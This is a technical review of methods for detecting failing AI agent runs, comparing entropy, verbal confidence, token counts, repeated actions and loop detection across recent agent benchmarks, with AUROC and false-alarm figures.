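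Oh and colleagues tested three signals, each averaged over the whole run, on τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which a second model plays the customer. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 as agents on retail and phone-support tasks, entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.66, and surprisal was about the same. The highest value for entropy is based on very few failures, because it came from Kimi's phone-support runs, 96.5% of which succeeded. In phone support, uncertainty also fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, which is the opposite of the pattern a monitor would be designed to detect.

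Most studies measure whether uncertainty predicts the outcome of a run, not whether it shows which step the reasoning went wrong at. Testing whether it shows the step is harder because every step needs a label. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues reviewed rate individual turns.

### How early do the signals work?

In *Last Step Matters*, a preprint from August 2026, Li, Yu and colleagues tracked uncertainty throughout each run. Their agents searched the web to answer 200 questions from BrowseComp (a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online), 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam (which tests expert knowledge). The agents used five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters: two versions of Qwen3.5, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. Each model attempted each question eight times, for a total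 of 25,840 runs. An agent could make up to 80 tool calls per run, and an LLM judge compared its final answer with the correct one.

At each step, Li and colleagues recorded entropy, perplexity, and the highest surprisal and entropy of any single token. They also had the agent state its confidence from 0 to 100 with every tool call (verbal confidence). The table gives the range of AUROC across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark once the runs had finished.

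| Signal | Value used | AUROC at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | Last step | 0.74 to 0.92 |
| Perplexity | Last step | 0.48 to 0.85 |
| Entropy | Highest step | 0.47 to 0.75 |
| Entropy | Average over the run | 0.27 to 0.74 |
| Highest surprisal of a token | Highest step | 0.57 to 0.76 |
| Highest entropy of a token | Highest step | 0.61 to 0.76 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2 on the Chinese questions, average entropy had an AUROC of 0.27, meaning that the failed run had the lower average entropy in 73% of pairs of one failed and one successful run. An alarm for high average entropy would therefore go off mostly on the successful runs. With the larger Qwen model on BrowseComp, the AUROC was 0.74, so higher average entropy was associated with failure. Operators would need labelled failures from their own model to know whether high or low entropy indicates failure. Single-token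 entropy peaks were more stable, probably because averaging over a long run hides brief uncertainty.

Verbal confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85 at the end of a run. But halfway through runs of at least 11 steps, no signal had a mean above 0.60, and even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. The highest halfway AUROC for verbal confidence was 0.67, with Kimi K2.6, but the results didn't improve consistently with model size. Using the lowest confidence so far instead of the latest raised the halfway mean only to 0.62. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers on all five signals, and none beat verbal confidence alone at any point. Even the halfway figures may overstate how well a live monitor would do, because nobody knows that a run is half finished until it ends.

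About 62% of the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have a precision of about 62%. An alarm raised halfway through a run whenever stated confidence was below 80 had a precision of 68%, and with a threshold of 90 the precision was 64%. The last column below is approximate because it is calculated from the averages that Li and colleagues report.

| Point in the run | Alarm if confidence is below | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate |
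|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80 | 62% | 68% | about 48% |
| Halfway | 90 | 96% | 64% | about 88% |
| End | 80 | 46% | 95% | about 4% |
| End | 90 | 76% | 88% | about 17% |

The agents were also overconfident. Their average stated confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end, but only 31% of the runs in that analysis succeeded. Overconfidence doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But a stated confidence of 80 can't be read as an 80% chance of success, so the threshold has to be set from recorded runs.

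The harness has to prompt the agent for verbal confidence, so it isn't telemetry in the usual sense. Prompting for it uses a few extra tokens and changes the agent's instructions. But verbal confidence requires no log-probabilities, so operators could use it with closed models such as GPT-6 Astra, although Li and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

The wording of the prompt could also have explained the poor results at halfway. In the main experiment, it asked how likely the next action was to return useful information, rather than how likely the run was to succeed. Li and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts that asked for the chance that the current path would lead to the right answer, one of them in a separate call to the model. With the larger Qwen model on the two BrowseComp sets, confidence was again a weak signal early on and informative only near the end. This largely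 rules out the wording as the explanation, at least for that model.

Which step the confidence comes from makes a big difference. Verbal confidence averaged over the whole run had an AUROC of only 0.65 to 0.76. Averaging probably explains part of the gap to Oh and colleagues' results, which were also averaged over the run and ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

Semantic entropy did well in the same study, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.84. Li and colleagues computed it for two of the models, using the final answers from eight runs on the same question. It beat verbal confidence on Humanity's Last Exam but did worse on both BrowseComp sets. However, it requires eight finished runs, so it can't give a warning during any of them, and it takes eight times as much compute as a single run.

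### Why the warning comes late

Li and colleagues attribute the late signal mainly to path switching, in which an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. Its confidence in the old line then has little to do with the final answer.

One of their examples asks for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65. Its confidence fell to 60 when it switched to the Nobel Prize clue, and to 55 when it combined the clues. That last search led to Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and confidence rose to between 85 and 95 as the agent checked him. An alarm set to go off below 60 would have gone off at the search that found the answer.

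Li and colleagues counted switches by searching the agents' text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs (an average of 8.5 per run), 70% of runs on the Chinese questions (4.7) and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam (1.3). The true numbers are probably higher, because a manual check showed that the search missed about a quarter of switches.

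Confidence predicted correct answers better after the last switch. Its correlation with correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark in the five steps before the switch, and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions could have caused both the switching and the poor predictions, so Li and colleagues also compared questions of similar difficulty, using GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp. AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones.

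This doesn't prove that switching is the cause. Five steps after the last switch, the agent has also read more and is closer to the end of the run, which could raise its confidence even without the switch. The finding is also hard to use in live monitoring, because a monitor can't detect during the run whether a switch will be the last.

On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for coding agents, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 at halfway with three of the models, and 0.79 to 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that early mistakes matter more on these tasks because commands change files, while an abandoned web search has no lasting effect. They also found fewer switches than on BrowseComp, with an average of 2.1 per run, and 50% of runs had at least one.

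But agents still switch more on TerminalBench than on Humanity's Last Exam. If switching alone explained why the signal comes late, confidence halfway through a run should be at least as informative on the exam as on TerminalBench. With GLM-4.7, confidence at intermediate points had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 on TerminalBench, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 on the three research benchmarks. The lasting effect of the agent's actions may therefore matter more than how often it changes direction. Li and colleagues report only verbal confidence for TerminalBench, so the result doesn't show that entropy works better for coding agents.

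### Does uncertainty add anything to behaviour?

An agent's behaviour may give earlier signs of trouble. In a small test on BrowseComp, Li and colleagues had another model, GLM-5.1, read unfinished runs by GLM-4.7 and look for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through the runs, this method had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for verbal confidence. At the end, verbal confidence scored higher, with 0.93 compared with 0.81.

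Dubey's test of the monitor without surprisal, mentioned above, measures more directly what uncertainty contributes. Removing surprisal changed the AUROC by 0.000, so on those data surprisal added no useful information beyond the other measurements.

Despite this result, surprisal could still predict failure on its own if, for instance, output length or the text of the steps carries the same information. Dubey's injected failures, such as loops and series of tool errors, are also easy to see in an agent's behaviour. An agent that misunderstands its task without outside interference might show it more in its token probabilities than in its actions. Still, an operator who already records behaviour needs evidence that log-probabilities are worth collecting too.

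Three papers propose combined measures that might show that an agent's reasoning has gone wrong. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) adds signs of repetition and incoherence to surprisal. *From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes RUPA, which traces how uncertainty spreads between related steps. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers and Aslansefat, 2026) combines the log-probabilities of several agents that work together.

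| Method | Data | Compared with | Result | When it was scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues | 279 tasks from τ²-bench, three closed models | The best of four other uncertainty scores | AUROC of 0.67 to 0.81, a gain of 0.04 to 0.20 | After the run, plus early warnings for failed runs only |
| Ma and colleagues | Three benchmarks, six open-weight models | The best of five other methods | Average AUROC of 0.58 to 0.86, a gain of 0.01 to 0.05 | After the run, plus partial runs for one model |
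| Custers and Aslansefat | One insurance workflow, three open-weight models | No other method | No AUROC reported | As each agent finishes its part |

### Surprisal combined with repetition and incoherence

TRACER starts from the idea that one bad episode can ruin a conversation that is otherwise fine. It gives each step a risk score

$$r_t = \max(U_t,\; \alpha R_t,\; \beta A_t,\; \gamma C_t)$$

U is the average surprisal of the step's tokens, excluding common function words, numbers and tokens that the model found very predictable. R measures how closely the agent repeats an earlier message. A is the difference in meaning between a tool call and its result, and C is the difference in meaning between the agent's message and the user's reply. The weights α, β and γ make the four comparable. The score for the run combines the average of its riskiest steps with the highest value, so one bad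 step still raises the score of a long run in which most steps are low-risk.

Tayebati and colleagues measure repetition by multiplying similarity in meaning by overlap in words. An agent that works through a list of customers writes messages with similar meanings but different names, so it scores lower than an agent that repeats itself exactly.

The agents used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. Tayebati and colleagues report relative improvements in AUROC of up to 37.1%. The largest gain was from 0.54 to 0.74, for GPT-4.1 mini as an airline's agent, and the smallest was from 0.65 to 0.69. They compare signals from the agent with signals from the user, but do not report what happens when only surprisal is removed, so the gain might come mostly from the measures of repetition and incoherence.

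For Gemini 2.5 Pro in the shop domain, TRACER crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 97% of failures, compared with 66% for semantic entropy. That detection rate is high, but the main paper gives no false-alarm rate for successful runs, and the AUROC for the same model and domain was only 0.67. If the alarm used the same score as the AUROC test, detecting 97% of failures would mean false alarms on at least 31% of successful runs, because a lower false-alarm rate would put the AUROC above 0.67. The actual rate would probably be well above this minimum.

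Ma and colleagues retested TRACER with six open-weight models. On τ²-bench, its AUROC ranged from 0.05 below that of plain entropy to 0.06 above it, compared with 0.04 to 0.25 above in the original tests. This suggests that TRACER's advantage depends heavily on the model. It doesn't refute the original results, because the models were different and Ma and colleagues were promoting a competing method.

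### Uncertainty that spreads between related steps

RUPA represents a run as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, and links connect the agent's current step to earlier nodes that it repeats, continues or responds to. Uncertainty flows along the links, so an early problem can raise the risk of a later step that depends on it, even if the model writes that step with confidence. The risk of a step is

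$$R_t = \lambda_u U_t + \lambda_h H_t$$

where U is the uncertainty of the step itself, H is the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps, and the two λ values are weights, both 1 by default. For the agent's own text, U comes from predictive entropy. For tool results, it comes from visible problems such as errors and empty responses.

The strength of a link depends on its type and the distance between the steps. By default, a link between repeated actions has a strength of 0.95, a link to the step just before has 0.35, and each further step of distance reduces the strength by a fifth. A link to the same action three steps ago therefore has a strength of 0.95 × 0.8², or 0.61, which is still stronger than the link to the previous step. The method then adjusts these values according to how reliable each kind of link is.

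Ma and colleagues tested these methods on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require tools. RUPA had the highest average AUROC with all six models, but AUROC varied much more between models than between methods. Plain entropy averaged 0.81 and RUPA 0.86 with Gemma 4 31B, compared with 0.49 and 0.58 with GPT-OSS-120B. An operator would therefore learn more about how well a monitor will work from the choice of model than from the choice of method. Entropy showed no special strength in coding, since its AUROC on Terminal-Bench was 0.50 to 0.73, which was lower than on τ²-bench for five models and practically the same for the sixth.

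There is some evidence that the graph adds information. With MiniMax-M2.7, removing it reduced the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, and a graph with random links did no better than no graph. RUPA also reached about 0.85 on GAIA runs with similarly low entropy, where entropy alone could not distinguish failures from successes. But Ma and colleagues, like Tayebati and colleagues, do not report a version without token-level uncertainty, so their results do not show whether entropy adds anything to the structure.

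In tests on unfinished GAIA and Terminal-Bench runs by MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA consistently did better than the other methods, particularly when it had seen only a small or moderate part of the run. Of the three methods, RUPA has the best evidence for warnings during a run, but that evidence covers only one model, and better ranking on unfinished runs doesn't establish a usable false-alarm rate.

In Ma and colleagues' preliminary results, the probability that Qwen3.5-27B assigned to its own text had an AUROC of 0.21 on the airline tasks of τ²-bench and 0.30 on the shop tasks. They describe this as close to guessing, but values so far below 0.5 are a strong signal in the wrong direction, as with DeepSeek's entropy above. In their main comparison, the same kind of score reached 0.55 with the same model on τ²-bench as a whole, and they don't explain the difference.

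### Confidence passed between agents

Custers and Aslansefat built an insurance system with four agents, which prepare data, build a model of insurance claims, review the work and explain it. For each agent, they calculate q, the inverse of the perplexity of its output. Fluent text can be wrong, so they use validation runs to convert q into a probability of success. A Bayesian network, which represents how probabilities depend on one another, then combines these into an estimate for the whole workflow. The workflow counts as successful only if the model, its review and its explanation all succeed. The estimate changes as each agent finishes, so it's available during the run.

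The system used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, all small models from earlier generations. Custers and Aslansefat ran each model on the original data and on 20 altered versions, with changes such as missing values, noise and shifted distributions. If the score could detect problems, it should have dropped on the altered data.

| Model | Average confidence, original data | Average confidence, altered data | Altered data sets on which the agents detected an error |
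|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 73.5% | 73.4% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.1% | 58.3% | 90% |

The score barely changed with any of the three, but it changed much more with temperature. It was 87% when all agents ran at a temperature of 0.2 and 59% at 0.7, and raising only the explanation agent's temperature from 0.7 to 1.2 lowered it to 43%. The network therefore responded to the randomness of the agents' text but hardly at all to whether their data were sound. Llama 2, the model with the highest confidence, also missed the most errors.

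## Do failing runs use more tokens?

Nearly every provider returns token counts, so if failing runs used noticeably more tokens than successful ones, operators could monitor almost any agent at very little cost.

An agent's failed runs are usually longer and use more tokens than its successful ones. Much of this gap seems to arise because agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often. When the same model attempts the same task several times, the attempts that use the most tokens succeed about as often as those that use a moderate number.

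### One agent on many tasks

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) has the largest comparison, covering 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents. The runs come from the public records of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source Python projects. All 19 agents took more steps on average when they failed, from 14% more for GPT-5 in the OpenHands harness to 112% more for a 32-billion-parameter model in SWE-agent. The agents' models range from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, so none is a current frontier model.

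An average gap doesn't show how well run length separates failures from successes. For that, Mehtiyev and Assunção report Cliff's delta (δ), which is the chance that a random failed run is longer than a random successful one, minus the chance that it is shorter. It converts directly to AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

The deltas of 0.17 to 0.57 correspond to AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.78, with a median of 0.69. Many of the uncertainty scores in the previous section fall in the same range, although the tasks differ. Counting steps requires no log-probabilities.

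An AUROC of 0.69 is too low for a useful alarm. If the logarithms of the step counts follow bell curves of equal width for failed and successful runs, a step limit that 5% of successful runs exceed would catch only about 18% of failures. For the agent with the highest AUROC, such a limit would catch about 30%.

These figures are step counts. The gap in tokens can be wider because each call's input grows as the run goes on. The 20-step run in the first section's example used 290,000 input tokens. At 40 steps it would use 980,000, more than three times as many.

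In *Beyond Accuracy*, Nashid, Ding and colleagues (2025) directly measured the tokens used by four commercial coding agents. They gave the agents 404 bugs whose fixes require edits in several separate places. The table compares failed repairs with successful ones.

| Agent | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost of a failed repair relative to a successful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | +44% | +38% | 1.3 times |
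| Gemini CLI | +440% | +233% | 5.4 times |
| Codex | +32% | +156% | 1.7 times |
| Claude Code | −69% (new input only) | +55% | 2.0 times |

Claude Code's figure is negative because of how the count treats cached text. New input, which the server had not cached, fell from 799 tokens in successful repairs to 245 in failed ones, but it was a tiny part of the total. Successful repairs read an average of 3.62 million tokens from the cache, and failed repairs read 111% more. Adding new input, cache reads and cache writes gives about 3.8 million tokens for a successful repair and 7.9 million for a failed one. A monitor that recorded only new input would therefore show failed repairs using fewer tokens.

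The bugs that the agents failed to fix were also harder. Fixing them required edits that differed more from one another and were often spread more widely across the code, so difficulty could explain part of the gap in token use. The figures for Claude Code are less certain than the others because it failed on only 29 bugs.

### When failures are not longer

Whether failures are longer also depends on when the agent stops. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 40 runs from each of three older agents, with about ten successes per agent. RepairAgent, which used GPT-3.5, averaged 22 steps in successful runs and 40 in failed ones. Its limit is 40 steps, so practically every failed run must have reached the limit. An agent that tests its fixes and keeps trying until one works will have long failures. AutoCodeRover stops after applying a patch, without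 testing it, and its failed and successful runs had similar average lengths.

With OpenHands, however, successful runs used more input tokens than failed ones and about as many output tokens, even though failed runs tended to be longer. Bouzenia and Pradel's introduction describes OpenHands' failures as token-intensive, but their detailed results show the opposite for input tokens. They suggest that the additional context helped the agent succeed. But there were so few successful runs that two or three in which the agent read large files could account for the difference.

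*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 agents on 26 programming tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. In each round, the agent receives a new request and continues with the code it has already written. Automatic tests then check all requirements that still apply, and the task ends at the first failure.

Later rounds have longer conversations, so Shen and colleagues compared passing and failing rounds at the same position in the series. Failing rounds produced 1.1 times as many output tokens as passing ones in round 1, with the ratio peaking at 3.1 in round 6. The round 6 figure is based on only 54 failures.

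This comparison controls for position, but not for the task or the agent. The amount of output varied widely between agents. Claude Opus 4.6 produced an estimated 734,000 output tokens per full task and Claude Opus 4.7 only 50,000, although Opus 4.7 scored higher. If a few wordy agents contributed many of the 54 failures, they could account for much of the gap. Shen and colleagues also point out that a difficult state of the code could cause both the failure and the extra output.

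### Many agents on one task

To remove the effect of task difficulty, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, and the gap reversed. An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how this can happen.

| Task | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Succeeds in 40 steps | Succeeds in 30 steps |
| Medium | Succeeds in 60 steps | Fails in 50 steps |
| Hard | Fails in 80 steps | Fails in 70 steps |

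Both agents take more steps when they fail than when they succeed. The strong agent takes 80 steps when it fails and an average of 50 when it succeeds, and the weak agent takes an average of 60 when it fails and 30 when it succeeds. But on the medium task, the only one where their outcomes differ, the strong agent succeeds in 60 steps and the weak agent fails in 50. Both agents take longer on harder tasks, and the strong agent takes ten more steps than the weak one on every task.

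In the real data, 416 of the 500 tasks had both successes and failures. On these tasks, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, so failed runs were 10% shorter. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%). All 19 agents tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, with correlations ranging from weak (0.13) to moderate (0.57).

The same-task comparison also has a weakness, because its successes and failures come from different agents. Strong agents contribute more of the successes, and some of them check their work extensively. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 in the Sonar harness spent 39% of its steps on validation. The reversal may therefore show only that stronger agents are more thorough. The data contain only one run per agent and task, so they can't show whether a given agent takes longer when it succeeds at a given task.

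### One model, one task, several attempts

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* compares runs of the same model on the same task. Eight models each attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks four times, using OpenHands. The researchers ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive and compared how often runs at each rank succeeded. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In a parallel analysis of output tokens, accuracy fell at the highest costs.

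This is the fairest test of whether high token use shows that a run has gone wrong, and the relationship is weak. It is also inconsistent, since the runs that use the fewest tokens do slightly worse than those that use somewhat more. Flagging whichever of four attempts used the most tokens would do little better than flagging one at random.

Token use also varies for reasons unrelated to failure. One run can use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another on the same task, although the twofold difference mentioned earlier is typical. On average, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order of token use on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and on the 100 that none of them solved, so a large part of the difference comes from the models themselves.

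Token use also jumps within a healthy run. In one run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the paper traces step by step, the peaks came when the agent opened files, created files, ran tests and wrote its final summary. These steps add new text to the conversation and are a normal part of the work.

Models also differ in how many extra tokens they use on tasks they can't solve. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 unsolved tasks than on the 230 solved ones, while Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. A token alarm would therefore have a much larger difference to detect for Kimi K2, though the difference is again between hard tasks and easy ones.

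### Which comparison can a live monitor make?

A live monitor tracks one agent on a task of unknown difficulty. It can compare the run with the same agent's earlier runs on other tasks, and in that comparison failing runs are longer. To compare the run with other agents' attempts at the same task, the operator would have to pay to run several agents on every task.

Run length can therefore still help predict failure despite the reversal, even if long runs fail more often because their tasks are hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using length as a standalone signal of failure, and the modest AUROCs support that advice better than the reversal does.

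However, the reversal changes what an alarm means. A long run may only indicate that the task is hard, so stopping it could be a mistake. In the invented example, a limit of 50 steps would end the strong agent's run on the medium task just before it succeeded. The alarm rate would also rise if the operator gave the agent harder work, even if the agent handled it well.

Length is also a late signal. To avoid stopping the strong agent's successful runs, the limit has to be at least 60 steps, so the alarm comes when the failing run is three quarters over. Based on the token figures used earlier, the agent has by then used 58% of the full run's input tokens, so stopping it still saves some money.

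A monitor could do better with an advance estimate of how many tokens a task should take, but human estimates of task time don't help much. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a developer would need for each task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* finds that these correlate only modestly with token use (rank correlation 0.32). Nearly 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

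The researchers also asked the agents to forecast their own token use. Each agent could first explore the code and run tests, but not fix the bug. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means those forecasts explained about 15% of the variation. All eight models tended to underestimate their use, so a limit set at the forecast would stop many healthy runs.

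Forecasts can also be expensive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as the task, and those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task, with a somewhat lower correlation. An operator might use such forecasts to identify jobs that are likely to be expensive, but they are too inaccurate to show whether a particular run has used too many tokens.

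### Why repeated actions may say more than totals

Totals, such as the number of steps in a run, don't show whether an agent is working through a long job or is stuck. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two runs of 32 steps each on the same bug. One agent, using Kimi K2, read the code first, tried several fixes that failed, and eventually passed a test. The other, using GPT-4, edited the code in its first step, then alternated between edits and runtime errors and never recovered.

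Bouzenia and Pradel labelled pairs of consecutive actions by hand, marking those in which the agent repeated an action unchanged. All three agents repeated actions this way more often in their failed runs.

| Agent | Repeated pairs in successful runs | Repeated pairs in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% |

These are shares of all pairs, so they don't automatically rise when a run gets longer. A monitor can also detect a repeated action as soon as it happens, whereas a total has to build up first.

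Nashid and colleagues found a related pattern in Gemini CLI's repairs. Three edits in a row, with no build or test in between, made up 11.6% of all three-step sequences in failed repairs and 4.5% in successful ones. The association with failure was stronger for five edits in a row, where the shares were 7.4% and 1.4%.

Successful runs can also contain a lot of repetition. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, agents viewed and edited the same files again much more often in expensive runs, even though those runs succeeded about as often as moderately priced ones. Three models repeated around half their file actions on tasks that every model solved. Returning to a file after a failed test is ordinary debugging, so a monitor should check for narrower patterns, such as an identical action repeated with no new result or a series of edits without a test.

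Failure patterns also differ between agents. When Claude Code failed, it spent 18% of its actions on edits, compared with 23% when it succeeded, and 15% on searching file contents, compared with 9%. A rule based on Gemini CLI's untested edits could easily miss these failures.

Mehtiyev and Assunção propose an even earlier signal, the share of an agent's first ten steps spent editing. Across 19 agents, those with a higher share had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.78. The agents they examined more closely began their runs in much the same way whether the task was simple or complex. Early editing may therefore help an operator choose an agent, but there is little evidence that it predicts which of that agent's runs will fail.

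Even a good rule for detecting repeated actions would miss many failures. OpenHands' runs averaged 29 steps, so a repetition rate of 1.3% means about 0.4 repeated pairs per failed run. More than half of its failed runs must therefore have had none.

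## Can loops and runaway token use be caught?

Loops are fairly easy to detect, although many failed runs contain no repeated actions. Dubey's monitor caught 48% to 100% of loops in tests with live agents. How to detect a loop depends on what repeats. A model can repeat the same text within a single response, or an agent can repeat the same tool call across steps while each response looks normal on its own. Token use can also get out of control without a loop if an outsider tampers with the material an agent reads or gains access to the operator's account.

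### Why repeated text keeps repeating

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has just written. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how this leads to loops in reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The model's attention mechanism gives each earlier token a weight when predicting the next one, and they found that most of the weight went to the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Once copies of a passage fill the recent text, they receive more and more weight, which makes another copy more likely. Entropy drops towards zero when the loop begins, because the model becomes almost certain of every next token.

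The pattern is the opposite just before a loop of repeated sentences. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones and counted words such as "But" and "Wait", which models tend to write at points of high entropy. These words were most frequent right before the repetition started. By then the model is usually stuck and keeps retrying, repeating the same ideas in different words.

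A monitor that flags only high entropy may therefore raise an alarm before a loop, but it will miss the loop itself. A monitor that flags very low entropy will catch the loop, but it may also flag an agent that is copying a file. Checking the text directly for repetition is simpler and doesn't require log-probabilities, but it can also cause false alarms because some correct answers are repetitive. In *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user's output broke off partway through a network address written in binary. According to the reply, the detector had apparently misclassified a long run of zeros as a loop.

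### Can a monitor warn before the text repeats?

Duan and colleagues tried to detect the circling before it turns into verbatim repetition. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish looping from normal text using the model's hidden states, the numbers that its inner layers compute. The monitor scores each new sentence with this classifier and adds the scores using CUSUM. To reduce false alarms, it flags a loop only when the total stays above the threshold for several sentences in a row. They calibrated the monitor on 50 normal responses per model and tested it on eight open-weight reasoning models, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal responses for each.

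| | Alarm after several sentences above the threshold | Alarm after one sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Loops detected early | 64% to 76% | 72% to 86% |
| False alarms on normal responses | 24% to 34% | 40% to 62% |
| Average warning before the text repeats | 1,306 to 1,872 tokens | 1,469 to 2,273 tokens |

The results show that loops have detectable precursors, but the monitor would also flag between a quarter and a third of normal responses, at least on the difficult problems in this test. Duan and colleagues call this false-alarm rate low, which is too generous.

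The early warning also saves little money. Suppose a model repeats a 100-token passage and a text check waits for 20 copies before it raises an alarm. A monitor that warns 1,500 tokens before the loop starts saves 3,500 tokens compared with the text check, or 17.5 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens. A false alarm that discards a healthy 10,000-token response wastes 50 cents, and in ordinary use healthy responses far outnumber loops. A text check is therefore the better choice if the only response to an alarm is to stop the model. An early warning could be worth more if the system used it to steer the model away from the dead end.

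*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) presents RADAR, a method that uses attention patterns to sort a model's reasoning into four states. These states help RADAR distinguish useful reflection from excessive reflection and from loops, and it intervenes when the reasoning gets out of control.

Customers of closed models can't use either method, and they can't run even a text check on the hidden reasoning of a model such as GPT-6 Astra. The token count arrives only at the end of the response, so the only practical protection against a loop in that reasoning is a limit on output tokens or time.

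### Which models loop, and when

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces appeared at least 20 times. For each problem, they sampled 20 responses at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.

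All nine models looped at low temperatures, and they looped less as the temperature rose. Smaller models looped more. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. Loops were also common in models trained on the output of a larger model. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the model whose output it was trained on, looped in only 4%. Harder problems led to more loops, too. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% to the easiest.

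Pipis and colleagues trace part of this to options that are easy to learn but lead nowhere, such as restating a fact. Suppose that the larger model takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The smaller model can't tell which of five possible steps is the right one, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. Restating the fact is now the most likely option, with 30%. At temperature zero, the smaller model therefore restates it again and again. In general, this happens when

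$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

where p is the probability of the easy option and n is the number of steps that the model can't tell apart.

A higher temperature makes the model more likely to choose other options, which largely eliminates looping. But it doesn't make the model better at identifying the right step, so the smaller models' responses remained much longer than the larger model's. Operators who raise the temperature to prevent loops may still pay for a lot of unproductive reasoning.

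Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. They used LoopBench, a set of 700 problems they designed to provoke loops. Some problems require long calculations, such as square roots to many decimal places, and others require careful tracking of many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Separating the two types of loop resolves most of the contradiction:

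| Model | Parameters | Responses that repeat statements | Responses that repeat digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 7 billion | 45% | 17% |
| | 14 billion | 37% | 19% |
| | 32 billion | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 10% | 19% |
| | 14 billion | 5% | 22% |
| | 32 billion | 4% | 26% |

Within each model family, larger models repeat statements less often. Loops of digits don't become rarer with size, and in Qwen3 they become more common. They also persist at a temperature of 1. The early-warning monitor doesn't cover them, because long runs of repeated digits can be part of a correct calculation.

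The models that Duan and colleagues accessed through an API, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, looped on 5% to 23% of LoopBench's problems but almost never on two other benchmarks of difficult questions. These models are no longer current, so the rates are weak evidence of how often today's frontier models loop.

### Detecting repeated tool calls

Loops of tool calls can be expensive. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, describes a model that sometimes kept calling the same tool for hours, once for 37 hours. On a single day, 83 calls to the model cost more than £400. These are one user's unverified figures, but they show that counting calls can miss high spending, because each call cost nearly £5 on average. Another post, *Gemini 2.5-flash stuck in a tool call loop*, reports a model that endlessly called one tool with the same parameters at temperature zero,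 and did so less often with reasoning switched off.

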